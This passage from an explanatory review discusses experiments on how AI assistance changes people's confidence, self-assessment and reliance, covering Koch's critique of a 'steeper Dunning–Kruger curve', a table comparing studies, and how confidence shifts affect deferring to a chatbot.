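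In one experiment, average confidence in the answers was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The group without AI included more people who had said they didn't know, but that can't explain the gap, because even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the rest of the group would have averaged only about 36.

In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they were at least 50% likely to be right. These stakes made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, but they still rarely said "I don't know" when the AI was available. In the experiment that measured confidence, a typical participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 8 cents.

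Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone who reasonably expects a language model to know about films has less reason to say "I don't know" after seeing its answer. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a lower threshold for answering from misplaced trust in the AI. GPT-5.5 and two other newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so the loss of accuracy would probably be smaller with them.

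### The argument against a steeper Dunning–Kruger curve

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI separates four things: the quality of what people produce, their understanding, their opinion of themselves, and the accuracy of that opinion. AI improves the product more than the understanding. People then judge themselves by the product, so their self-assessment becomes less accurate or fails to improve. If a chatbot writes ten tactful messages for Dana, for example, she may come to think she is tactful. Koch disputes the popular claim that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect stronger, because that claim covers only ability and perceived ability.

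The logic test partly supports Koch's account. With ChatGPT, people's estimated scores were 3.5 points higher and their real scores 3.6 points higher, so their self-assessments rose with their results. But Koch also describes a widening gap between self-assessment and results, and on this test the gap was about the same size with and without AI.

The evidence also suggests that people don't mistake the AI's ability for their own. Participants' estimates of their unaided logic scores stayed the same after they used ChatGPT. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised with or without AI and then predicted their score on a final test of six questions. Those who had practised with AI alone underestimated their scores by 0.5 questions, and those who had practised without AI by 0.9. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

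The film experiments fit the argument better, provided "product" means how good an answer looks. Confidence rose while accuracy fell, so people can't have been judging themselves by the actual quality of their answers.

None of these experiments measured understanding, so Koch relies on a study of students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they later did 17% worse without the tutor than students who had never had it. This result is worrying for learning, though it doesn't show what the students thought of their own ability. Koch presents the argument as a synthesis for others to test. Its most useful part so far is the distinction between what people can do alone and what they can do with help.

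### Why confidence fell in one experiment and rose in others

The experiments asked about confidence in different things.

| Experiment | What people had seen of the helper on the task they rated | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | Its supposed identity | Own first answer | Lower with a machine than with a human |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing yet, but its confidence on earlier questions | Own first answer | Closer to the AI's confidence |
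| *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* | A complete written plan | "Planning this event" | Little change on average |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Its answers to all 20 questions | Joint score and unaided score | Joint score overestimated, unaided estimate unchanged |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Usually its answer | Final answer | Much higher with AI |

Confidence rose most when people rated an answer that the AI had usually supplied, so the rise was mainly in confidence in the AI. Confidence changed much less when people rated answers they had given before seeing the AI's. The planning question was ambiguous because someone who had copied half a plan could be rating her own ability or the finished plan.

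The results of the two experiments on first answers are also compatible. The dots experiment compared working with a machine to working with a human, while the income experiment compared people with themselves before they encountered the AI. A person could become more confident while working with a machine and still be less confident than she would be with a human partner.

### Effects on the next decision to rely

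In Lee and Moray's model, people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves, so some of these changes increase reliance and others reduce it. Feeling less sure beside a machine makes people defer to it more. Deferring helped in the dot task because the partner was better than they were, but it would have been harmful with a poor partner.

When people's confidence rises towards the AI's, it has the opposite effect. Suppose Dana reads 64% of messages correctly but thinks she gets 70% right, and correctly believes the chatbot gets 80% right. She should accept its answer when they disagree, and she probably will. If months of confident replies raise her estimate of her own accuracy to 82%, she will start to overrule the chatbot, although neither has become more or less accurate. The income experiment offers some support for this. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those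 whose confidence matched their accuracy less well missed more of its useful corrections (a correlation of 0.34).

People who overestimate how well they did with a machine's help tend to rely on it more if they credit the machine for the result. Before the logic test, participants thought ChatGPT would beat their own unaided score by 4.9 questions, and afterwards they put the difference at 6.1. The real difference was about 4.2, judging by the earlier sample. Relying on ChatGPT was still the right choice on average, but people who think it makes few mistakes have little reason to look for them.

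It matters when people stop answering "I don't know," because those who admit they can't tell may look for better evidence. A curt six-word message often contains too little to show whether the writer is angry. Dana might ask her colleague if she recognized this, but she may never ask once a chatbot has given her a plausible reading.

None of these experiments used a socially demanding task. Planning a dinner party comes closest, but the researchers counted steps, and nobody had to judge how a guest would feel. Predicting incomes meant judging people, but only from facts such as age and job. The results could well differ for social tasks. People may have felt less sure about the dots because they expected a machine to be good at them, and few people expect a machine to be good at reading anger. Feedback also limited how far people's confidence moved towards the AI's, but Dana rarely finds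 out whether she read a message correctly.
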